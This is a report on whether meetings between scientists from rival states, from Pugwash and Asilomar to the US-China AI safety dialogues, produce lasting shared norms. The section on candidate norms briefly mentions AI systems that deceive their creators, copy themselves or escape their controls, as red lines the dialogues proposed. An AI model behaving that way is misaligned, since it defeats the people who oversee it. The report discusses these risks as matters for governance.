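# Whether contact between scientists builds lasting shared norms on AI safety across rival states

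## What contact, norms and rivalry mean here

Governments and foundations pay for scientists from rival states to meet, including, now, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers from the United States and China. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, lists $100,000 for a US-China dialogue on AI run by the Brookings Institution and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks at another dialogue. Funders hope that researchers who get to know one another will come to share standards for building AI safely, and that those standards will hold when their governments quarrel. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied a related idea, the contact hypothesis, which holds that personal interaction between members of two groups reduces prejudice between them, especially under favourable conditions such as equal status and a common goal.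 Physicists and biologists tried a similar approach to nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War.

In September 2024, Tang Jie and Sam Bowman signed the same statement in Venice. Tang is chief scientist of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, and Bowman works at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western AI scientists that began in 2023, lists both as signatories. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and urged states to cooperate on it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened the series to the Cold War scientists' conference that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

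The two scientists then went home to companies that build competing models. Their governments compete too, and rivalry here means that each state treats the other's lead in AI as a threat to its own security or prosperity. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that Washington restricts Chinese firms' access to the advanced chips that AI development needs. We can't tell from the two signatures whether the Venice meeting changed how Tang or Bowman thinks a laboratory ought to behave, or whether it changed anything at Zhipu or Anthropic.

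### Three forms of contact

Scientists from rival states meet in roughly three ways. In a dialogue, they discuss a problem for a few days and perhaps draft a text together. In an exchange, one of them studies or works in the other's country, often for months or years. In joint research, they work on the same experiment or paper, which means sharing data, methods and credit. Dialogues tend to draw senior people who can spare a few days, while exchanges mostly involve students and younger researchers, so the two could fail for different reasons.

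A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting on a political or security problem between people who do not speak for their governments. When officials join in a private capacity, diplomats call it Track 1.5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* gives the example of a US-China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 until 2019 and included think-tank experts as well as retired and serving officials. According to the United States Institute of Peace, officials at such meetings can suggest ideas without fear of publicity and take what they learn back home, though people sometimes talk more openly when no official is in the room.

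The boundary is blurry. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* finds no satisfactory way to define the field by who takes part, because participants range from complete outsiders to officials "acting in their private capacity". Siddiqui and colleagues class IDAIS as Track II, for example, yet its Venice signatories included a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. In such cases it is more useful to ask how close each participant is to power than to argue over the label.

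### What counts as a norm

A norm is a standard of proper conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) emphasize the "oughtness" of norms in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the standard account in political science. In their account, people who break a norm meet disapproval, and people who keep it earn praise or, once everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction.

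That makes a norm different from several things that meetings also produce. A friendly attitude is not a norm, because Bowman might like and trust Tang yet have no view about when a company should withhold a dangerous model. A signed statement proposes a norm, but people may not expect the signatories to follow it. Government policy can force a laboratory to test its models even if every engineer there thinks the tests are pointless, but the testing will stop when the policy ends unless a norm has developed by then.

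Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what people say about conduct. When the United States kept using land mines in Korea, for example, it went to some trouble to explain why it had to, and they take this as a sign that it recognised an emerging norm against mines. They treat whether a norm exists and whether states obey it as separate questions, because otherwise nobody could ask whether norms affect behaviour.

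One possible AI safety norm is a red line, an action that an AI system or its developer must never take. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed several, including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human direction, or deceive their creators. It would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company was complying, because the banned work would happen inside a laboratory. A company that has not built a self-copying system may also have lacked the ability to do so, rather than shown restraint. The scientists seem to have recognized the difficulty, since at their 2025 meeting in Shanghai they asked for "verifiable" red lines and an international body to coordinate the checking.

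Testing before release is easier to observe, because a release has a date and outsiders can ask which tests came before it and whether a developer ever held a model back because of a bad result. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang* (2026), a Chinese news item that reproduces the statement from the IDAIS meeting in London that April, contains a fairly precise version of this norm. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyberattack capability that trigger testing and, where needed, a delay, and would write this into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. The signatories thought delay especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights after release. A company that held back such a model while its competitor went ahead would be putting itself at a disadvantage, which would be very strong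 evidence of a norm.

A third candidate norm is a duty to report incidents, such as a model that escapes its controls or helps an attacker. The London signatories asked for something similar when they called for signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks to be shared across borders. Compliance is hard to judge because an absence of reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it. An observer would have to learn of an incident later from another source, then find out who had reported it and how colleagues treated those who hadn't.

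### From a meeting to a lasting norm

For contact to produce a norm of any of these kinds that lasts, four things have to happen.

1. Contact changes the people who take part.
2. The change reaches their profession at home.
3. It reaches the people who control laboratories and states.
4. It survives a crisis.

The list draws partly on earlier work on Track II. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Clingendael, 2013) divides the process into socialising participants, filtering ideas and transmitting those ideas into policy. In *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye similarly examined whether participants in security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia came to think about security more cooperatively, and whether the dialogues affected wider society or official policy. The list includes survival of a crisis because that is when a safety norm between rivals would be most valuable. A durable norm here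 means one that people still follow after the meetings stop, the participants change or relations between the states worsen.

A chain like this can fail even when every step looks plausible. If each of the four steps had an even chance of working, and the steps were independent, the whole chain would work one time in sixteen. The figures are made up and the steps are surely not independent, but the arithmetic is a reason not to infer from one step's success that the whole chain will succeed.

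The evidence also covers the steps unevenly. Psychologists who study contact have mostly tested whether it changes participants. They typically ask participants how they feel about the other group, and sometimes check for generalisation, the spread of a changed attitude from the people met to their whole group. Historians have mostly asked whether scientists influenced leaders and weapons programmes. Both groups seem to have paid less attention to what happens among colleagues at home, which practitioners regard as a weak point. Practitioners use the term "re-entry problem" for the difficulty participants have in keeping or spreading changed views once they return to colleagues who did not take part. Caucasus Edition (2010) describes participants in workshops between parties to a conflict who leave with more moderate views and then usually come under pressure at home to give them up.

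Some participants can change how a company tests its models without first winning over the profession. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, who signed the IDAIS statement from Beijing, is one example. But a practice that depends on one person's conviction may end when that person leaves, so this report still treats winning over the profession as a step toward lasting norms.

Agreement among experts doesn't guarantee agreement among governments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 intergovernmental session on AI. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure.

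### How norms spread, and what experts can do

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life cycle of a successful norm into three stages. During emergence, people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for the protection of the wounded and those who treat them, which led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough states are persuaded, the norm cascades, and further states adopt it with little pressure at home because they want to belong and to look legitimate. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop arguing about the norm. Professions contribute much to this stage, since training teaches doctors or engineers what to value as well as what to know.

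A norm can spread slowly for decades and then quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink count more than eighty years from the first women's suffrage convention, in 1848, to 1930, when twenty states had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The two suggest that such cascades rarely begin before about a third of states have adopted the norm, and add that many norms never get that far.

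For AI, the support of critical states is probably a better thing to watch than the one-third rule. Finnemore and Sikkink define critical states as those without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. The ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join. But a norm against releasing untested frontier models could persuade a hundred governments and still achieve little if the United States or China stayed out, because the leading developers are in those two countries. In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, the proposals from Beijing and London are still at the emergence stage.

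The scheme does allow for quieter influence. Finnemore and Sikkink mention an old argument about European integration, that officials who keep working together on technical tasks form habits of trust, which in time change what they regard as proper. They suggest that Track II diplomacy "may follow a similar logic", but they don't test this.

A second idea explains why leaders would listen to scientists. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and remedies and whom policymakers consult. In Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject, members share four things: values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for what counts as sound knowledge, and a policy project. Chinese and American researchers who use the same safety benchmarks but disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control would not meet this definition.

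According to Haas, such communities gain influence when leaders face a problem they do not understand and ask for help. The experts' views last longest if they also get government jobs. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Haas's study of the Mediterranean clean-up, where ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, may be another example. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s and spent years positioning themselves to influence policy.

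Haas gives some reasons for caution. He reports that earlier scholars of informal ties between officials of different governments found that these ties weakened as an issue rose to high politics, which is roughly where AI now stands. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that researchers have mostly looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Single cases can show that experts sometimes matter, but they provide little evidence of how often experts try and fail. Haas recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it wasn't, and comparing policy before and after its involvement.

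### What else could explain a shared norm

If a norm appears on both sides after scientists have met, the meetings may have played no part in it. Any case, whether from the 1950s or last month, has to be tested against four other explanations.

Self-selection is the tendency of people who already think well of the other side to seek contact with it. The same tendency applies to people who already worry about AI. The Chinese scientists in the Carnegie Endowment's account were concerned years before IDAIS existed. Of the 33 people whom IDAIS lists as signatories in Venice, 19 had signed at one of its two earlier meetings. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) records an April 2026 event whose speakers included Xue Lan and Max Tegmark, both of whom had signed IDAIS statements before. If the people who attend are already convinced, comparing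 them with colleagues who stayed at home will overstate the meeting's effect. Organisers could address this by recording people's views beforehand or by choosing participants by lot, though they are unlikely to choose Turing Award winners that way.

The two sides may also have wanted the same thing all along. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, leaving out international declarations to capture what each side tells its own public. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. IDAIS can't have caused all of this overlap, since China already had rules on transparency in recommendation algorithms in 2021. The researchers graded the overlap by judgement and didn't formally measure how far coders agreed, and Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Still, the finding goes against the forum's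 interest as much as it serves it, because countries that already agree have less need of a meeting. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) forecasts that joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI may make progress in China, while proposals about loss of control probably won't. Norms that require one side to give up something it wanted are therefore better evidence that contact had an effect than norms that suit both.

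Events can push two governments toward the same policy. A wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks would give Washington and Beijing each a reason to demand testing before release, even if their scientists had never met. Contact might still matter, because Haas expects leaders to look for advice after crises and failed policies, and scientists who had met could have a proposal ready. Their influence would show if the governments adopted the scientists' wording and thresholds, and not only the general idea of testing, which worried officials would have had anyway.

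Last, people make statements for show. Signing one is easy, and it can bring a scientist prestige, give a funder something to report, and make a government look responsible. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of the risk of losing control of AI, for the first time on record according to DigiChina's *Forum*. Its contributors found it unclear whether China's leaders share the worry as AI safety researchers understand it. Even empty statements have some value as evidence, by the same reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink applied to land mines, because a speaker who pretends to honour a standard must think that somebody in the audience holds it. They are much weaker evidence of what the speaker will do when keeping the standard means falling behind a rival.

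## 1954 to 1972: Allport's hypothesis and the first East–West meetings of scientists

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the contact hypothesis its standard form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He wrote mostly about race in the United States, where some ships and housing projects had begun to mix black and white people who had worked and lived apart. Social scientists studied whether this changed white attitudes. Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, reviews the research behind the book and shows that the results were mixed.

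In 1946 Brophy found that white merchant seamen thought better of black people the more voyages they had made with black crewmates. Five years later, Deutsch and Collins compared mixed housing projects in New York with similar but segregated ones in Newark. About three quarters of the white housewives in the New York projects favoured interracial housing, compared with a quarter in Newark. The seamen and tenants had little say in whom they worked with or lived beside, so self-selection probably explains little of the difference. In a 1936 Alabama study, however, white students from the North grew more prejudiced, on average, with each year they spent at college in the segregated South.

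Allport concluded that contact helps only under certain conditions, and named four. The groups should have equal status in the situation, because an employer who meets black people only as servants learns nothing that would change a low opinion of them. They should have a common goal, as the members of a sports team do, so that each person has a practical reason to want the others to do well. They should have to cooperate to reach it, without competing as groups. Authorities, law or custom should support the contact, because people learn what behaviour is acceptable partly from those in charge.

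Research by Wilner and colleagues from 1955 fits the last condition. White tenants in mixed housing projects expected their neighbours to approve of friendliness toward black families, while those in segregated projects feared ostracism for it, a situation close to the re-entry problem.

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested whether shared goals could reduce hostility between groups. His team took 22 boys of about eleven to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, split them into two groups and set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes. The boys were soon raiding each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals and films did not reduce the hostility. The experimenters then created problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply and a truck that would not start. Hostility fell slowly and,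 as Pettigrew points out, the first encounters of this kind had little effect until they were repeated. The experiment illustrates how shared goals might reduce hostility, but it had too few boys, and no comparison group, to prove that they do.

None of these people were experts who answered to rival governments. A seaman who came to like his crewmates did not have to report on them to an official when he got home. Seamen and tenants also kept living alongside the people they had met, whereas scientists from rival states may see each other for only a few days a year. Sherif could cut off the water to both groups at once because he ran the camp, but no one has that kind of control over two superpowers. Reducing prejudice, which was Allport's aim, would also not be enough, because Soviet and American physicists of the 1950s could admire each other's work and still build bombs for use against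 each other's cities.

### The Pugwash conferences

In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement about the hydrogen bomb that became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. It had no connection to Allport's book. The eleven signatories, who included Albert Einstein and the French communist physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, asked scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Only one signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Soviet bloc.

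The first such conference met two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count 22 participants, four of them from the Soviet Union. Most of the others came from the United States and its allies, and one each came from Poland and China. Scientific Russia, a news site, lists three Soviet scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko, an administrator at the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

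The meetings soon settled into a routine. A small committee chose whom to invite, often on the recommendation of a past participant. Participants spent three to five days discussing papers they had read beforehand, on the understanding that nobody would later attribute remarks. The organisers picked good hotels, put on banquets, concerts and picnics, and set aside small rooms for private talks. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

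The organisers said that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalty aside for the sake of discussion. Kraft and Sachse think the organisers knew this was mostly untrue. Delegates took up national positions throughout, especially during crises, but the claim gave them a reason to attend and to return after bitter meetings. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, just before Pugwash was due to meet in Vermont. The meeting went ahead, though Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's secretary general, later recalled that the news "cast a deep shadow over the gathering".

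Chinese scientists attended Pugwash on and off for only a few years, starting with the physicist Zhou Peiyuan in 1957. Barrett's *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* draws on Chinese archives to show that senior Communist Party officials helped choose the delegates, shaped their message and set their aims, which included winning over sympathetic foreigners and displaying unity with Moscow. That unity broke down in the early 1960s, and Chinese scientists stayed away until the 1980s. Pugwash had no Chinese participants when China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. A reviewer of Barrett's later book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, adds that even meetings that served mainly as propaganda gave the Chinese delegates some real scientific discussion. But their attendance depended on the party's foreign policy, and the friendships they made at Pugwash did not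 keep them coming once that policy changed.

### The test ban of 1963

Noema's article on IDAIS credits Pugwash with the partial test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Historians have made the fullest case for Pugwash's role in the test ban and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to a summary of their work by Open Philanthropy, an American foundation.

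In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The governments then agreed to send scientific experts to Geneva, in a meeting separate from Pugwash, to work out whether violations of a test ban could be detected. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the experts compared ways of detecting an explosion, such as sampling the air and recording sound and seismic waves. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection.

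President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after the experts finished. All three powers stopped testing that autumn, after what CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls "many hurried tests". This is good evidence that scientists from rival states can agree on technical facts and that their agreement can affect policy. But governments had chosen these experts and asked them a question they already wanted answered, so the episode provides little evidence about unofficial meetings.

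Khrushchev, under pressure from the Soviet military, ended the halt in testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed American tests within weeks. Talks on a permanent ban continued, but the sides could not agree on what the Geneva experts had left open. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors that might have been tests. Khrushchev hated the idea, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

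At the Pugwash conference of September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way around this. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1962) describes their plan for a large network of automatic stations that would record seismic waves in sealed boxes. Host countries would hand over the boxes at intervals, and an international body would read the records. Foreigners would not have to live on Soviet soil, and the six scientists expected the body would then need "very few on-site inspections". American negotiators had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed posts and inspections, but the six scientists made the boxes central to their scheme.

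Politicians quickly took up the scheme, which six scientists had signed at an unofficial meeting. In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they could bring a ban nearer, according to a New Zealand newspaper report archived in Papers Past. In December, about three months after the meeting, Khrushchev made an offer that recognisably included the scheme. He would accept three stations and two or three inspections a year, and his published correspondence with Kennedy shows that he agreed to move two of the stations at the president's request.

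But Khrushchev took only the part that suited him, offering three stations when the scientists had wanted a large network. That month, a British minister told Parliament that unmanned stations could help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary, as Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W* (1962) records. American officials also doubted that anyone could make the boxes tamper-proof.

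The two sides then argued over the number of inspections a year. The Soviet Union had offered three in 1960, when the American figure was 20, but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Now Khrushchev again offered two or three. The Americans came down to between eight and ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in 1963. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work. Informal talk had left the two sides further apart than they realised. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador had privately named a figure of two to four, but Kennedy replied that the ambassador had spoken only of eight to ten.

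They never closed the gap, and in the summer of 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside. The treaty left out underground tests, so it required no inspectors or sealed boxes. The United States had first proposed a similar limited ban in 1959. After the treaty, underground testing continued routinely, and France and China tested in the atmosphere.

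Pugwash's clearest contribution was therefore to the treaty that failed. Burr and Montford give other causes for the treaty that succeeded: public fear of fallout, the Cuban missile crisis, secret messages between the leaders, and a shared wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Washington worried most about China getting it, and Moscow about West Germany. Scientists had helped spread the public's fear, and the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had warned of fallout. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, which seems about right for the test ban.

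Pugwash probably had little direct influence in Washington. Kraft and Sachse report that Paul Rubinson, a historian of the test ban and American Pugwash, shows that the American government viewed leading Pugwash figures with suspicion. They had to work through colleagues closer to power. Eisenhower's science advisers developed the case for a test ban in 1958 from inside the White House and did not need Pugwash to get a hearing.

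### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down incoming missiles. In the 1960s some American scientists and strategists came to think that such defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If one side could stop 200 warheads, the other could restore its threat by building 200 more, often at lower cost, so defences would speed up the arms race. Defences would also tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, because a system that might fail against a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation of a country that had already lost many of its missiles.

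The political scientist Emanuel Adler built a well-known argument around this idea in 1992. He argued that a community of American experts worked out the theory and the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. In his account, the meetings then helped spread it to the Soviet Union, and it ended up in the 1972 treaty. Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" through which people made and kept up connections.

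Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows them into the Soviet Union. Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022) examines each link in Evangelista's evidence. The best-supported link is persuasion. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defence, but he had become more sympathetic later that year, after several more informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind.

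The large conferences may not have been enough for this. Americans and Soviets who knew each other through Pugwash set up a smaller forum, the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, and Evangelista's evidence suggests that the extra meetings were crucial. Martin gives plausible reasons. Soviet scientists could read the argument in American journals, but only in terms of American interests. In person, an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again a few months later. The Soviet listener also had some basis for judging whether the American meant it.

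Persuading the scientists did not quickly change Soviet policy. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused and defended them as a way of saving lives. The summit took place more than two years after the head of the Pugwash delegation had changed his mind. Kosygin either had not yet heard the new view or was not convinced by it.

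Soviet officials then began to pay closer attention. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. Government officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. By the middle of 1968, Moscow had agreed to negotiate on missile defences as well as offensive weapons. The treaty followed in May 1972 and allowed each side two defended sites, later cut to one. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

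The sequence fits the view that scientists helped to change Soviet policy, and Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* partly credits Soviet scientists who came to accept the American position. But Martin reports only very limited evidence that they appealed directly to their leaders, which isn't surprising given Soviet secrecy. The scientists certainly had access, since some of them and some of their superiors knew members of the leadership personally.

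The Soviet decision to sign can also be explained without the scientists. Soviet leaders could have picked up the argument against missile defences from American officials, who had put it to Kosygin directly at Glassboro. They also wanted some arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. Defences were expensive, Soviet engineers had trouble making them work, and the leaders may have feared that the Americans would build a better system. The Soviet Union was also catching up with the United States in offensive missiles, and limits on defence would protect that gain.

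Evangelista replies that none of these considerations was decisive, because some people in Moscow were still optimistic about the technology. Martin finds the evidence unclear and considers two possibilities about equally likely. Either the leaders had already given up on missile defence and would have signed regardless of what the scientists said, or they still had hopes for it and the scientists' warnings were crucial in persuading them to accept limits. Martin nevertheless calls the case "a big win" for Track II, which seems generous given that the scientists may have made no difference to the outcome. It would be fairer to say that Pugwash very probably changed some influential minds and may have affected a treaty.

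It is also one of the most favourable cases available. Martin chose it to learn how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, so a funder can't use it to predict what an ordinary one will achieve. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, warns that Pugwash is difficult to research because its conferences are private and its structure is complex. After reading that review, Open Philanthropy judged that Pugwash had "a strong claim" to have influenced national and international politics. The evidence on the missile treaty is stronger for influence on a few Soviet scientists than for influence on the Soviet government.

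### Pugwash and Allport's four conditions

Pugwash met some of Allport's conditions rather well, though nobody ran it with him in mind. The leading participants were nearly equals. Many were physicists of about the same age who had made their careers in the 1930s, and a few had known each other before the war. From 1958 the committee that ran the conferences had three members each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch both became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior official of the Soviet Academy. Their political standing at home was far from equal, since Topchiev had direct links to the Kremlin while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders. This may help explain why the best evidence of Pugwash's influence comes from Moscow, even though scientists were less free to speak there.

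The participants shared the common goal of avoiding nuclear war, and presumably all held it sincerely, but it was so broad that it was compatible with almost any policy. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences to spread its own proposals, and some Western critics thought it succeeded and the scientists were its unwitting tools.

Cooperation is harder to judge, since participants spent most of their time in discussion, often along national lines. The work on the sealed boxes most resembles the problems that Sherif set the boys at Robbers Cave. Six people from two hostile countries worked on a practical problem that neither country could solve alone, and they produced a proposal that the leaders of both countries considered. The study group met repeatedly, and Sherif's experiment also needed repetition.

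Allport's last condition, the support of authorities, fits Pugwash least well. In a housing project, support from the management makes it safer to be friendly. American scientists had little official support until around the Moscow conference of 1960, when the American and British governments began to see the meetings as useful and to send advisers. Soviet scientists had their government's support from the beginning, but officials decided who could travel, tried to dictate what delegates said and had them watched. The historian Fabian Lüscher, whose work Martin cites, describes how Soviet delegates tried to satisfy both sides. They could lose their place if they departed too openly from the official line, and the Westerners would stop trusting them if they merely repeated it.

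The surveillance may even have helped, since one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who, Evangelista suggests, could have carried American arguments straight to the top leadership. But this kind of control makes it hard to tell how contact affected the participants, because a Soviet delegate who agreed with an American might have changed his mind or might have been told to agree. The quarrel at the 1967 conference is therefore useful evidence, because two delegates both following instructions would have been unlikely to contradict each other in front of foreigners.

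## 1972 to 1991: A secret weapons programme and a shared test-ban experiment

In April 1972, a month before the missile treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet leadership had already decided to break it. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme at the end of 1971. Soviet biologists kept meeting Western colleagues for the next two decades while the programme grew. In 1986 Soviet physicists let Americans set up instruments near a nuclear test site.

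The biologists and physicists belonged to the same Academy of Sciences and, from 1985, lived under the same leader. Comparing them gives some idea of what had to be in place before contact between scientists could restrain a weapons programme.

### How Western genetics became an argument for weapons

Britain's draft of the convention had banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspection, but Leitenberg reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its stocks, but nobody had the right to check whether the Soviet Union was doing the same.

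The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was stagnating by the late 1960s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of the stagnation to Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose rejection of genetics Stalin and Khrushchev forced on Soviet biology until 1964. One former weapons scientist claimed that the military command had considered closing the programme.

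Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist in his thirties, helped to revive the Soviet biological weapons programme. He had extensive contacts in the West, and Zilinskas thinks he probably learned from them about the new techniques for cutting and joining genes. He was also a rising party member and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov feared Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind and decided that promising military benefits was the quickest way to get money for it. He could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens.

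Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the weapons institutes and later defected, said that Ovchinnikov made his case in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik had not read it, but friends in the Academy had told him its contents. Ovchinnikov supposedly complained that the leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas can't confirm the quotation, but it fits what several former weapons scientists said in interviews for his and Leitenberg's history of the programme. These scientists thought Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves and wanted political influence and money for the scientists he favoured.

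Ovchinnikov could not have done this alone. The military's General Staff had the final say on new weapons, and Zilinskas names Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov as the main champion of biological weapons there. Ovchinnikov also did not strictly need foreign friends to follow Western science. His colleague Alexander Bayev recalled first taking notice because of a 1969 article in *Nature*, in which Jonathan Beckwith's group at Harvard described isolating a gene, and news that Congress had voted $10 million for genetics. Ovchinnikov could have found his argument in a library, though contact with the West may have brought it to him a little sooner.

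The government then created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the weapons research. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the whole programme, which also included laboratories under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, and its reserve factories could have produced thousands of tons within a year of an order.

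The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude. The United States had tried to show that it had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Until mid-1971, however, the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Leitenberg calls this scheme foolish but concludes, from interviews and from the lack of any mention of it in the Central Committee documents, that it did not affect the Soviet decision.

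### Five Soviet biologists at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. The summer before, prominent American researchers had asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the participants voted to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day, American officials adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

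Fredrickson lists five Soviet participants. Bayev, Vladimir Engelhardt and Andrei Mirzabekov came from the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow. Yuri Berlin and Mikhail Kolosov came from the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, which Ovchinnikov directed. Bayev spoke for them at the end, saying that they agreed with the consensus and that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

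Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, states that the "affable members of the Soviet delegation" were involved in the secret weapons programme, but he doesn't say what each of them did. The evidence is strongest for Bayev, whom historians of the programme list with Ovchinnikov among the four scientists behind the memorandum to the Central Committee. The evidence for Berlin and Kolosov is mainly that they worked at the Shemyakin Institute. A later director said the institute was one of five in the Academy chosen to carry out government decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985 on what he called biosecurity, and Zilinskas treats his remarks as evidence of Ovchinnikov's role in the weapons programme. They don't show what Berlin or Kolosov worked on or knew. Engelhardt and Mirzabekov worked at the same institute as Bayev, which is even weaker evidence of involvement.

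The participants at Asilomar did not debate biological weapons because, Cobb explains, the new convention, which came into force a month later, seemed to have dealt with them. Bayev could therefore endorse everything the conference decided without giving up anything that mattered to the weapons programme. Containment rules protect laboratory workers, and a weapons laboratory needs such rules as much as any other.

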